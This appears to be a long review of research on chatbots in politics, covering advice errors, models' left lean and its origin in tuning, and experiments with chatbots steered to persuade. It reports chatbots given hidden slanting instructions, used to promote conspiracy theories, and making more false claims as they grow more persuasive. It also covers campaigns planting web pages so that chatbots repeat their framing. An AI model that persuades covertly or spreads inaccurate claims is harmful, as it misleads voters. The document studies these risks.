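For just over half of the voters, Gemini chose a party that matched them better than the one they had voted for. It chose the same party for about a third and a worse match for 12%. It chose the best available match for 68%. The improvement in match was 43% larger for the voters least interested in politics than for those most interested, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

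Gemini seems a less reasonable substitute for a voting advice application than these results suggest. Such applications, like Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, are websites that compare a user's answers with the parties' positions. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, whereas the scoring formula would have recommended it to about 20% and only 15% had voted for it. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2%, compared with about 5% under the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP.

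Atkinson and Saproza cannot say why. The AfD may appear more often in the training text, or Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts. Wahl-O-Mat users can look up how it reached its result, while Gemini users would have no sign that another method pointed to a different party. The test also covers only three issues, and people have other reasons for rejecting a party that agrees with them on those. No voter saw the advice, so nobody knows how many would have followed it.

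The effect on an election would depend on how many people asked. If 2% of German voters asked Gemini and half of them followed its advice, the AfD's share would rise by 1% of the gap between 29% and 15%, or 0.14 percentage points, assuming those voters resembled the ones in the survey. Judging by the October figures for Claude, even 2% may be too high for direct requests.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 midterm races, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported that 13.9% of the October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied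 that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the website.

The *Washington Post* asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every American county. Schaul and Duncan report that ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Mistakes like these can lose someone a vote without changing anyone's opinion. They might also reduce trust, but only among users who notice them.

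### Who asks

According to the two-step flow theory, people who pay less attention to politics get their political ideas from people who pay more. Conversation logs don't record how closely users follow politics, so the evidence on whether chatbots reach less attentive people is indirect.

Some evidence suggests that politically engaged people ask chatbots about politics most. Political use of Claude rose with primaries, which mainly attract committed voters, and it rose most in Oregon, which had the highest turnout among the states with May primaries. Voting advice applications are a discouraging precedent because their heaviest users are young, highly educated and very interested in politics. Atkinson and Saproza expect chatbots to be better at reaching less interested people, who already use them for health or money questions. That is plausible, and Google's AI summaries reach people who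 never chose to consult a chatbot, but neither point shows that uninterested people ask about politics.

In the invented tax example, asking a chatbot raised an inattentive voter's chance of changing their mind from 0.08 to 0.80. If only one in 50 such voters asks, the average chance across the group rises from 0.08 to about 0.09, so even an extremely persuasive chatbot may barely change the group's opinion.

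Voters' attention also varies from one contest to another, much as leadership varied by subject in Decatur. Someone who follows a Senate race closely may know nothing about the judges further down the ballot. One reader of the Free Systems article commented that they use chatbots for county council elections and other contests that the news barely covers. Anthropic also found people more willing to ask for a decision in these kinds of contests. In such contests, even an engaged citizen can be the inattentive voter of Zaller's model, with few existing opinions and little other information to compare with the chatbot's answer.

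## Which way chatbots lean and where the lean comes from

When researchers ask language models survey questions about policy, most models answer much as strong Democrats do. The same models look far more moderate when asked to vote on bills or decide court cases. When other models graded their replies to real users' political questions, they rated most of the replies neutral. A description of a chatbot's lean should therefore specify which questions it was asked and whom it was compared with.

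### Forty-three models among politicians and voters

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, since updated with models from 2026) uses the methods that political scientists use to place members of Congress from left to right. These methods place people closer together the more alike they vote, without assuming anything about what they believe. The team had 43 models vote on the same items and answer the same questions as three groups of Americans.

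| Compared with | Questions | Where the models landed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress | 1,221 floor votes since 2007 | Mostly between the parties, but liberal on civil rights |
| 16 Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026 | Left of the moderate conservatives Roberts and Kennedy, but most agreed about equally often with both parties' appointees |
| 60,000 voters | 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study | All on the Democratic side, many close to strong Democrats |

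The models look moderate on bills and court cases partly because they don't side consistently with either party. The liberal answer to a survey question about banning assault rifles is obvious, but the description of a bill or lawsuit often doesn't make clear which position is liberal. A model therefore sides with one party on one vote and the other party on the next, and its average falls in the middle, as it would if it voted at random. Many Supreme Court decisions are also unanimous or nearly so, which makes it easy to agree with both liberal and conservative justices.

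The models also rank differently on the two tests. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative on bills and among the most liberal on the survey, while Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE was the reverse. If the tests measured the same thing, the rankings should have been similar. The survey is probably the better guide to what users read, since people are more likely to ask a chatbot about gun control than about a particular floor vote.

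Aldahoul and colleagues also measured how consistently each model took one side. They coded liberal answers as −1 and conservative answers as +1 and calculated the variance. If a share p of the answers is liberal, this works out as

variance = 4 × p × (1 − p)

The result is 1 for an even split and 0 for always taking the same side. On policy questions, the models averaged 0.60, or about four liberal answers in every five. They were about as consistent as strong partisans, who averaged 0.61. The median voter scored 0.79, or nearly three answers in four on one side.

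The lean varies by issue. A large majority of models were to the left of the average strong Democrat on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, but most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on gun control, immigration and taxes. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Among eight models compared in detail, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini was the most conservative on climate.

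Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a model's moderate average hides strong positions that offset one another. That is true of Mistral Large, but across all models and issues, strong positions were far more often liberal than conservative. About half of all positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

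All these questions told the model to play a part, for example "Pretend you are a U.S. voter", so the answers might reflect how a model portrays an American voter. But the role-play did not create the lean. The team reworded the survey instruction and also tried removing the role-play, and in both cases agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the instruction was to answer "as an LLM", several models declined to take positions, but those that still answered most questions agreed with their earlier answers at above 0.6.

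A stronger objection to these tests is that they demand a one-word answer. In Timoneda's scripted conversations about abortion, all but one of the systems usually gave no view. If a model leans left when it has to choose between "support" and "oppose", users may see much less of that lean when it can set out both sides.

### What tuning adds

Developers make a chatbot in two main stages. They first train a base model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then tune it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer. Aldahoul and colleagues put the survey questions to the base and tuned versions of three families of models, five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" first.

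| Model family | Shift to the left after tuning, 2022 questions | Shift to the left after tuning, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

On the 2022 scale, strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The base models mostly scored near voters who identify with neither party, although Llama was already between weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 questions. After tuning, all three models scored close to strong Democrats. The team concluded that tuning creates the lean or greatly amplifies it, and that the training text is not the main cause.

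The training text may matter more than that conclusion suggests. The base models came out near the centre because they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which could reflect balanced training text or just the lack of a consistent character. A base model can write like any of the many people whose text it was trained on, while tuning makes it answer as one helpful, careful assistant. If people who write that way lean left, tuning could move the model left without anyone at the company intending it. Metaxa and Engler cite research with a similar finding, that training models to be more truthful could make them lean left.

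Whatever the mechanism, the shift happens at a stage the developer controls, which supports the argument that ownership matters. xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average in the survey comparison, though still on the Democratic side. The evidence on tuning comes from only three families of openly available models. The team dropped a fourth, Mistral Nemo, because its base version chose whichever answer came first.

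### Real questions, and other models as judges

Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether the lean appears outside surveys, using 1,019 political conversations that people had with older versions of ChatGPT. They sent each user's first real political question to five newer models. Three other models judged the original answer and the five new ones without being told which model wrote each, and a label counted if at least two judges agreed. The results cover the 883 questions on which all three judges gave a usable judgment.

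| Model | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.6% | 64.4% | 6.0% | +23.5 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.9% | 76.2% | 2.9% | +18.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.6% | 79.6% | 2.8% | +14.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.6% | 79.4% | 4.1% | +12.5 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.4% | 66.2% | 13.4% | +7.1 points |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 12.8% | 80.8% | 6.5% | +6.3 points |

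Every model leaned left on balance, but much less than the survey suggests. Between 64% and 81% of each model's answers were neutral. The models differed most from the original answers on subjects such as criminal justice, racial justice and economic inequality, where the older ChatGPT was usually neutral and most of the newer models were liberal.

Grok gave conservative answers more often than any other model, but a fairly high share of its answers were liberal. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice. Roughly a third of its "conservative" answers came from users' requests for alternate histories involving the Nazis, so those answers are weak evidence of how Grok would describe something like a tax bill.

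The judges' percentages are less reliable than the order of the models. Agreement between pairs of judges averaged only 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, each of which also made one of the systems being judged, although the paper describes the judges as coming from other laboratories. If the judges themselves lean left, they may count mildly liberal answers as neutral. That would hide part of the lean in every row of the table, but it would be less likely to change the order of the models.

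Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users, too, overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt led many models to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted.

### What companies aim for

AI companies have commercial reasons to look neutral and, in the United States, a political one. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) notes that a July 2025 federal executive order aims to keep "woke" AI out of government. Meta says it wants its models to explain both sides of a contentious issue, and Google has moved from restricting Gemini's answers about elections toward presenting both sides. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more detailed standards and tests.

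Anthropic's standard is even-handedness, which *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of work from opposing sides, such as an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. A model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Anthropic later reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model acknowledged opposing political perspectives substantially more often than Opus 4.7.

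These scores are consistent with the survey results, because a model can argue both sides equally well on request and still favour one when nobody specifies a side. It might write equally good essays for and against a rent cap, but answer a plain question about rent caps almost entirely by discussing their effect on construction. Anthropic's test would mostly miss that kind of framing.

The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The higher figure shows that the two models apply a rubric consistently, but both could miss the same problems. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, when the models disagreed, GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user asked.

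OpenAI aims for objectivity. According to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), its test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded five ways, from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. A model loses marks if it:

- dismisses the user's viewpoint
- amplifies the user's political language
- presents political opinions as its own
- covers one side more fully than another without being asked to
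- refuses a political question without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst model, o3, scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. The models were least objective when answering emotionally charged liberal questions.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies, including those about recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If about 3.3% of conversations are political, as Zu found in the WildChat archive, the estimate implies bias in at most about 0.3% of political replies. That is still very low, but it depends on OpenAI's rubric and on OpenAI's own model as the grader.

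A different standard can give almost the opposite impression. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so bias or sourcing must account for many of the other failures.

People disagree about what counts as a neutral answer. If most voters support a rent cap, most economists oppose it, and the two main parties are on opposite sides, a chatbot could give each party equal space or put either the public's or the economists' view first. Each choice looks slanted to someone who prefers another. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because it implies deviation from a known neutral point. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

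Metaxa and Engler question whether neutrality is desirable. They argue that misinformation is more common on the political right, so treating both sides alike could make chatbots less accurate. Conservatives could reply that AI companies would then be deciding what counts as misinformation. Whichever view is right, researchers can still establish that a model is to the left of the median voter on welfare without deciding where it should be.

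### From the media to the model

OpenAI left web search out of its test, but many chatbots now search before answering questions about current politics, so part of their lean may come from the pages they find. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) classified the news sites that three companies' search models cited. Left-leaning sites received 14.5% of the citations from OpenAI's models, 23.6% from Perplexity's and 26.3% from Google's. Right-leaning sites received between 0.3% and 1.2%. Most of the other citations went to centrist sites, and the sites cited most often were overwhelmingly of high quality.

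This pattern could arise without anyone programming a political preference. If few right-leaning outlets have high reliability ratings, a search tool that favours highly rated outlets will seldom cite right-leaning ones. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) also found that GPT models with web search tended to cite credible, left-leaning sources. The test design partly explains that result, because the models were checking claims that the website PolitiFact had already checked, and about half of their answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim.

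In Iceland, by contrast, the lean was to the right. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) matched 153 of an AI system's references to Icelandic news outlets whose audiences had been surveyed, and 57% of these references were to outlets with right-leaning audiences. A chatbot's sources may therefore lean the same way as a country's easily found outlets.

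A chatbot can also cite an outlet without repeating its claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that AI answers mostly linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines did. But the chatbots failed less often than the search results, and failures included repeating a false story as true. Citation counts show which sources a chatbot had available and credited, which is weaker evidence of lean than the answer itself.

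Developers seem to treat elections differently from other subjects. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* reports that sites such as news outlets made up about 86% of ChatGPT's sources for questions about the midterms, compared with 41% for all the prompts Evertune ran in July. Evertune, which sells AI marketing services, suggests that developers deliberately favour trusted sources on election topics.

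### Campaigns that write for chatbots

Political campaigns have begun to publish web pages for chatbots to use. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) follows Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature. When asked whom to support in the primary, a chatbot had recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd used CampSight, a tool from a progressive group that recruits young candidates, to find weaknesses in his online presence. He published a question-and-answer page about himself, and the chatbot then favoured him.

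One candidate's before-and-after test is weak evidence, since chatbots can give different answers to the same question anyway. Lloyd's race was also an easy case, because so little had been written about the candidates that one new page could matter. A new page about a presidential candidate would have to compete with thousands of news stories. Still, Caucus AI, a company that studies chatbots' political answers, found that new text on Wikipedia could appear in a chatbot's answer after only about 12 minutes.

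*US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes a presentation that the consulting firm Visigent prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, material on Reddit and YouTube, and paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite. The firm would track the chatbots' answers and keep altering the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. The presentation was a sales pitch, so it is not evidence that the campaign bought the plan or that the plan would have worked.

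A party may also influence chatbots by repeating the same message. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes Evertune's study for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. In the study, chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republicans' economic message, which combined more energy production with cheaper government, than of the Democrats' scattered arguments. According to the study, models reproduce a frame more coherently when campaign pages, official records and news coverage all use it. Both firms have an interest in telling campaigns that they need help, but the explanation is plausible.

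If this is right, a chatbot can pass a party's framing on to voters even when its developer has no political aim and tuning has pushed its general lean the other way. Voters may also lose a useful cue, which is knowing who wrote the message. Someone who reads "Fish. Family. Freedom." on the website of Mary Peltola, the Democratic Senate candidate in Alaska, knows that her campaign wrote it. Three chatbots repeated the slogan in Caucus AI's tests, and whether a reader could tell where it came from depended on how clearly they named the source.

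Website owners can also make their sites easier for AI tools to read. The public affairs firm Dewey Square found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual standards were more open to these tools than centre-left or highly factual ones. The left-leaning pattern in citations could therefore change if reliable outlets block AI companies while less reliable ones give them access.

### Different users, different weeks

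A single measurement of a chatbot's lean can miss differences in how it answers different users. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, with two invented users. One opposed abortion, gun control and diversity programmes and worried about vaccines. The other held the opposite views, and neither named a party. The researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those given to a user who had revealed nothing.

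ChatGPT mentioned "economy" and "local" more often to the Republican-sounding user, and "democracy" and "global" more often to the Democratic-sounding one. The two most similarly worded sets of answers were those for the user who had revealed nothing and those for the Democratic-sounding user whose views were in ChatGPT's settings. This similarity fits a default lean to the left, but eight questions and two stereotypes can't show how common the effect is. The Princeton test of ChatGPT's memory, which found only small average shifts, is better evidence on that point.

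Chatbots' answers also change over time because companies update models and instructions and the web changes, so a survey of their politics can be out of date within months. In the replayed conversations, liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones by 8.6 points for GPT-3.5 and by 2.1 points for GPT-4.

Repeated monitoring, such as AI Watchman's weekly questions, detects such changes by comparing each round of answers with earlier ones. Real changes are hard to tell from random variation, though. Suppose a chatbot normally refuses 10% of questions about abortion, and a monitor asks 100 of them a week. Chance will often move the result by about 3 points, so a rise to 13% is very weak evidence of a change, but a rise to 20% would be hard to explain by chance. If the monitor follows 300 topics and flags any result that had a one-in-twenty probability of occurring by chance, it will get about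 15 false alarms a week. A one-week jump on one topic, like the rise in GPT-5's refusals about abortion, therefore needs particular caution.

Tracking several chatbots at once can help explain why one of them changed. Duncan and Schaul (2026) report in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* that the share of ChatGPT's answers citing the Ballot Brief fell from 22% to 4% after the *Washington Post* told OpenAI about its first round of tests. Claude's citations of the site rose between the same two rounds, so a general change in the web probably doesn't explain ChatGPT's drop. OpenAI may have fixed the problem after hearing about it. But Ballotpedia, a long-established election site, had been blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings and lifted the block at about the same time. ChatGPT may have cited the Ballot Brief less partly because it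 could read Ballotpedia again.

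## Experiments in which a chatbot is told to argue one side

The best-known experiments on chatbots and political opinion use steered chatbots, which are told to favour one side. Researchers ask paid participants their opinion of a policy or a candidate, have them talk with the chatbot for several minutes and then ask again. Nearly everyone receives the message, so the experiments mainly measure the acceptance half of Zaller's model. In one study, Trump supporters who talked with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In another, British people who talked with a chatbot arguing for a policy they disagreed with moved about 15 points toward it.

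### From conspiracy theories to politics

The political experiments grew partly out of work on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with a language model durably lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. According to influential theories, counterevidence should do little because such beliefs meet psychological needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggested instead that earlier corrections may have failed because the evidence was not compelling enough or did not address the believer's own reasons. A language model can answer those reasons one by one.

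Before the 2024 election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026, *Dialogues on Democracy*) recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI fact-checked the particular claim each person made and tailored its case either to the person's information or to their values. Both versions lowered confidence in the claim more than a control conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. Appealing to values worked no better than supplying information. The firmest believers' confidence fell the most, though it also started highest.

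*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for or against it. A version without safety guardrails raised belief when arguing for the theory as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version did nearly the same. Participants rated the chatbot more favourably when it promoted the conspiracy, and their trust in AI rose more, so how much users like a chatbot is a poor guide to whether it is telling them the truth. A second, corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs.

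### Candidates in three countries

Hause Lin and colleagues applied the method to real elections in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. Each then talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two, chosen at random. The researchers told the chatbot to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the participant's views. Participants knew it would try to persuade them. The researchers ran similar experiments in 2025 about the main candidates in Canada and Poland.

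Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that in Canada and Poland, opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved by up to 10 points. People who already preferred the candidate became only slightly more favourable.

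*Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that about one in 10 participants in Canada and Poland went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Americans may have moved less because they already had firmer opinions of Trump and Harris, which would fit Zaller's model.

Candidate preference is closer to a vote than a policy opinion is, but it is still a survey answer. About a third of the initial shift remained when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. A campaign would therefore gain most from conversations shortly before people vote, which is also when people ask chatbots the most about elections.

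### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published on the same day as Lin's. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could collect their payment after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, so most people seem to have been willing to go on.

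The average chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with its position. Someone who starts at 25 and moves 15.2 points has covered about a fifth of the distance to full agreement. Burn-Murdoch gave the same weight to chatbots that were not trying to persuade. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues varied many features of the chatbots to see which ones mattered.

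| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.50 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| Replies chosen by a model that predicts persuasion, open models | 2.32 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times the training computation, with the same tuning | 1.83 |
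| Replies chosen by a model that predicts persuasion, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |
| Extra training on successful persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers tuned them all the same way. Among commercial models, which companies tune in different and undisclosed ways, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, both thought to be much larger. It also moved people 3.5 points more than another version of GPT-4o that is thought to be the same size, so that difference probably comes from tuning. A company could therefore make its chatbot noticeably more persuasive in an update without meaning to.

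The researchers also tuned models to persuade. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a free model with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a campaign or a foreign government doesn't need a leading AI company's cooperation to build a persuasive chatbot, although it would still have to get people to use it.

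Giving the chatbot information about the user made it only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, and trained other models on nine further facts such as age and party. No version increased persuasion by more than a point. This counts against the fear, familiar from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, that the danger lies in secret profiles of voters. But a chatbot without a profile still gets information about its user from the conversation and can respond to each objection, and the experiments measure only what a profile adds to that.

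Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, which conflicts with Hackenburg's results. Hackenburg found that conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5, in samples large enough to detect differences that smaller studies could miss. Some of that advantage may come from length, because a nine-minute conversation has room for many more claims than a 200-word message.

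### Facts, and invented facts

The number of factual claims was the best predictor of persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments. The researchers gave chatbots one of eight prompts, several based on techniques from research on human persuasion, such as storytelling, which is supposed to lower resistance, and moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. The prompt to supply facts and evidence did best, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing did worse than the basic prompt, and so did deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen at length to voters and exchange personal experiences with them.

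Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in effects across all their experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. These are only correlations, and a prompt that produces more claims may also change the length or tone of the replies. The correlation across the eight prompts was 0.76, but with so few prompts the true value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99.

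Lin's study is a more direct test because the researchers told some chatbots to argue without facts or evidence. Myers and Rosenbluth report that this reduced persuasiveness by about half in one trial, while PsyPost puts the drop at more than half. Facts therefore seem to matter a great deal, but chatbots can still persuade people without them.

A later study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), casts doubt on the advice to pack in more facts. It gave four newer models Hackenburg's exact prompt and compared the results with those from a plain instruction to persuade. The prompt raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 by between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, differences small enough to be due to chance. It cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Newer models may already use plenty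 of facts when told to persuade, which would leave the prompt little to add, but that would not explain why GPT-4.1 became less persuasive.

It is also unclear why the facts are persuasive. People may weigh each fact and find the argument convincing, or they may treat a long list of figures partly as a cue that the chatbot knows the subject. The second explanation is plausible because few people can check 20 claims in nine minutes.

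Across Hackenburg's experiments, 81% of the chatbots' claims were more accurate than not, according to an AI fact-checker whose scores closely tracked those of human professionals. Chatbots were less accurate when they were more persuasive. Of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was prompted to use facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. That version was also about 12.5 points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move opponents by 26.5 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

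The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims than it did with the ordinary prompt for facts, but it was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the *Nature* and *Science* studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed to make more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing false ones.

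In all three countries in Lin's study, chatbots arguing for the more right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though all the chatbots were told to be factual. The training text may contain fewer accurate arguments for those candidates, or the candidates may have given the chatbots less accurate material. The researchers used an AI tool to check the claims, so political bias in that tool could also explain part of the gap.

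An instruction to be accurate can sometimes limit persuasion. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, prompting GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. This makes sense when nearly all the evidence is on one side. The instruction would protect people much less on a question like whether to cap rents, where a chatbot can make a one-sided case against a cap using only true statements about construction, or for one using only true statements about eviction.

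### A slant that users did not know about

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans to use a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for two tasks. Unlike Lin's participants, who knew that the chatbot had a side, these participants were not told. The researchers created the slant by adding a hidden instruction to everything the participant typed.

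In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure political topics before and after learning about them. Conservatives tend to support some of these topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end, and liberals tend to support others, such as multifamily housing. Fisher and colleagues compared people who used a slanted chatbot with people of the same party who used a neutral one. On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift in both parties. On the conservative topics, it shifted the opinions of Democrats but not of Republicans, who probably had little room to become more supportive.

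The liberal chatbot moved people in both parties away from the conservative topics. On the liberal topics it did no better than the neutral chatbot, because the neutral chatbot had already moved both parties in the liberal direction. A chatbot told to be neutral can therefore still shift opinions. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people had no cues from party leaders to guide them on such little-known issues.

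In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They made a first budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final one. The table gives the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot leaned against their party.

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
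| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All the changes are in the direction of the chatbot's slant, although the last is small enough to be due to chance. A budget is a more demanding test than an opinion scale, since giving more to one service means taking money from another. But the money was imaginary, and the researchers invited people to revise their first answer after getting advice.

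Of all the steered experiments, this one most resembles consulting an opinion leader. In 81% of conversations about the obscure topics, the participant began by asking what the topic was. Only about 6% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion on these topics, but many adopted its slant anyway. In the budget task, 48% asked for its opinion. People who noticed the slant shifted toward it about as much as those who did not. People who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less, though they may also have differed in other ways.

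The study was small, used a model that was already dated, and measured opinion only straight after each conversation. The chatbots were also more slanted than a company would probably risk. On a standard political quiz, the neutral version refused to take a stance on 76% of the questions, while the conservative version refused on 6% and the liberal version on none. Participants knew little about the topics, so the results are better evidence of how people form opinions than of how they change settled ones.

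### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) directly compared chatbots with the ways campaigns already persuade people. In the first experiment, 5,198 Americans either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a persuasive video, or watched an unrelated video as a control. The chatbot and the persuasive video both argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state tuition at public colleges. In the persuasive video, a teacher spoke for three minutes about undocumented students who did well at school but could not afford college.

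On a five-point scale of support for such policies, the chatbot moved people 0.36 points and the teacher 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The difference between the two was well within chance at both times. The chatbot's effect lasted about as well as the teacher's, so there is no sign here that opinions formed in conversation with a chatbot are unusually durable. On the scale, 57% of the effect remained, but less than half remained when measured by the share of people supporting in-state tuition, which was about 13 percentage points higher at first and about 5 points higher later.

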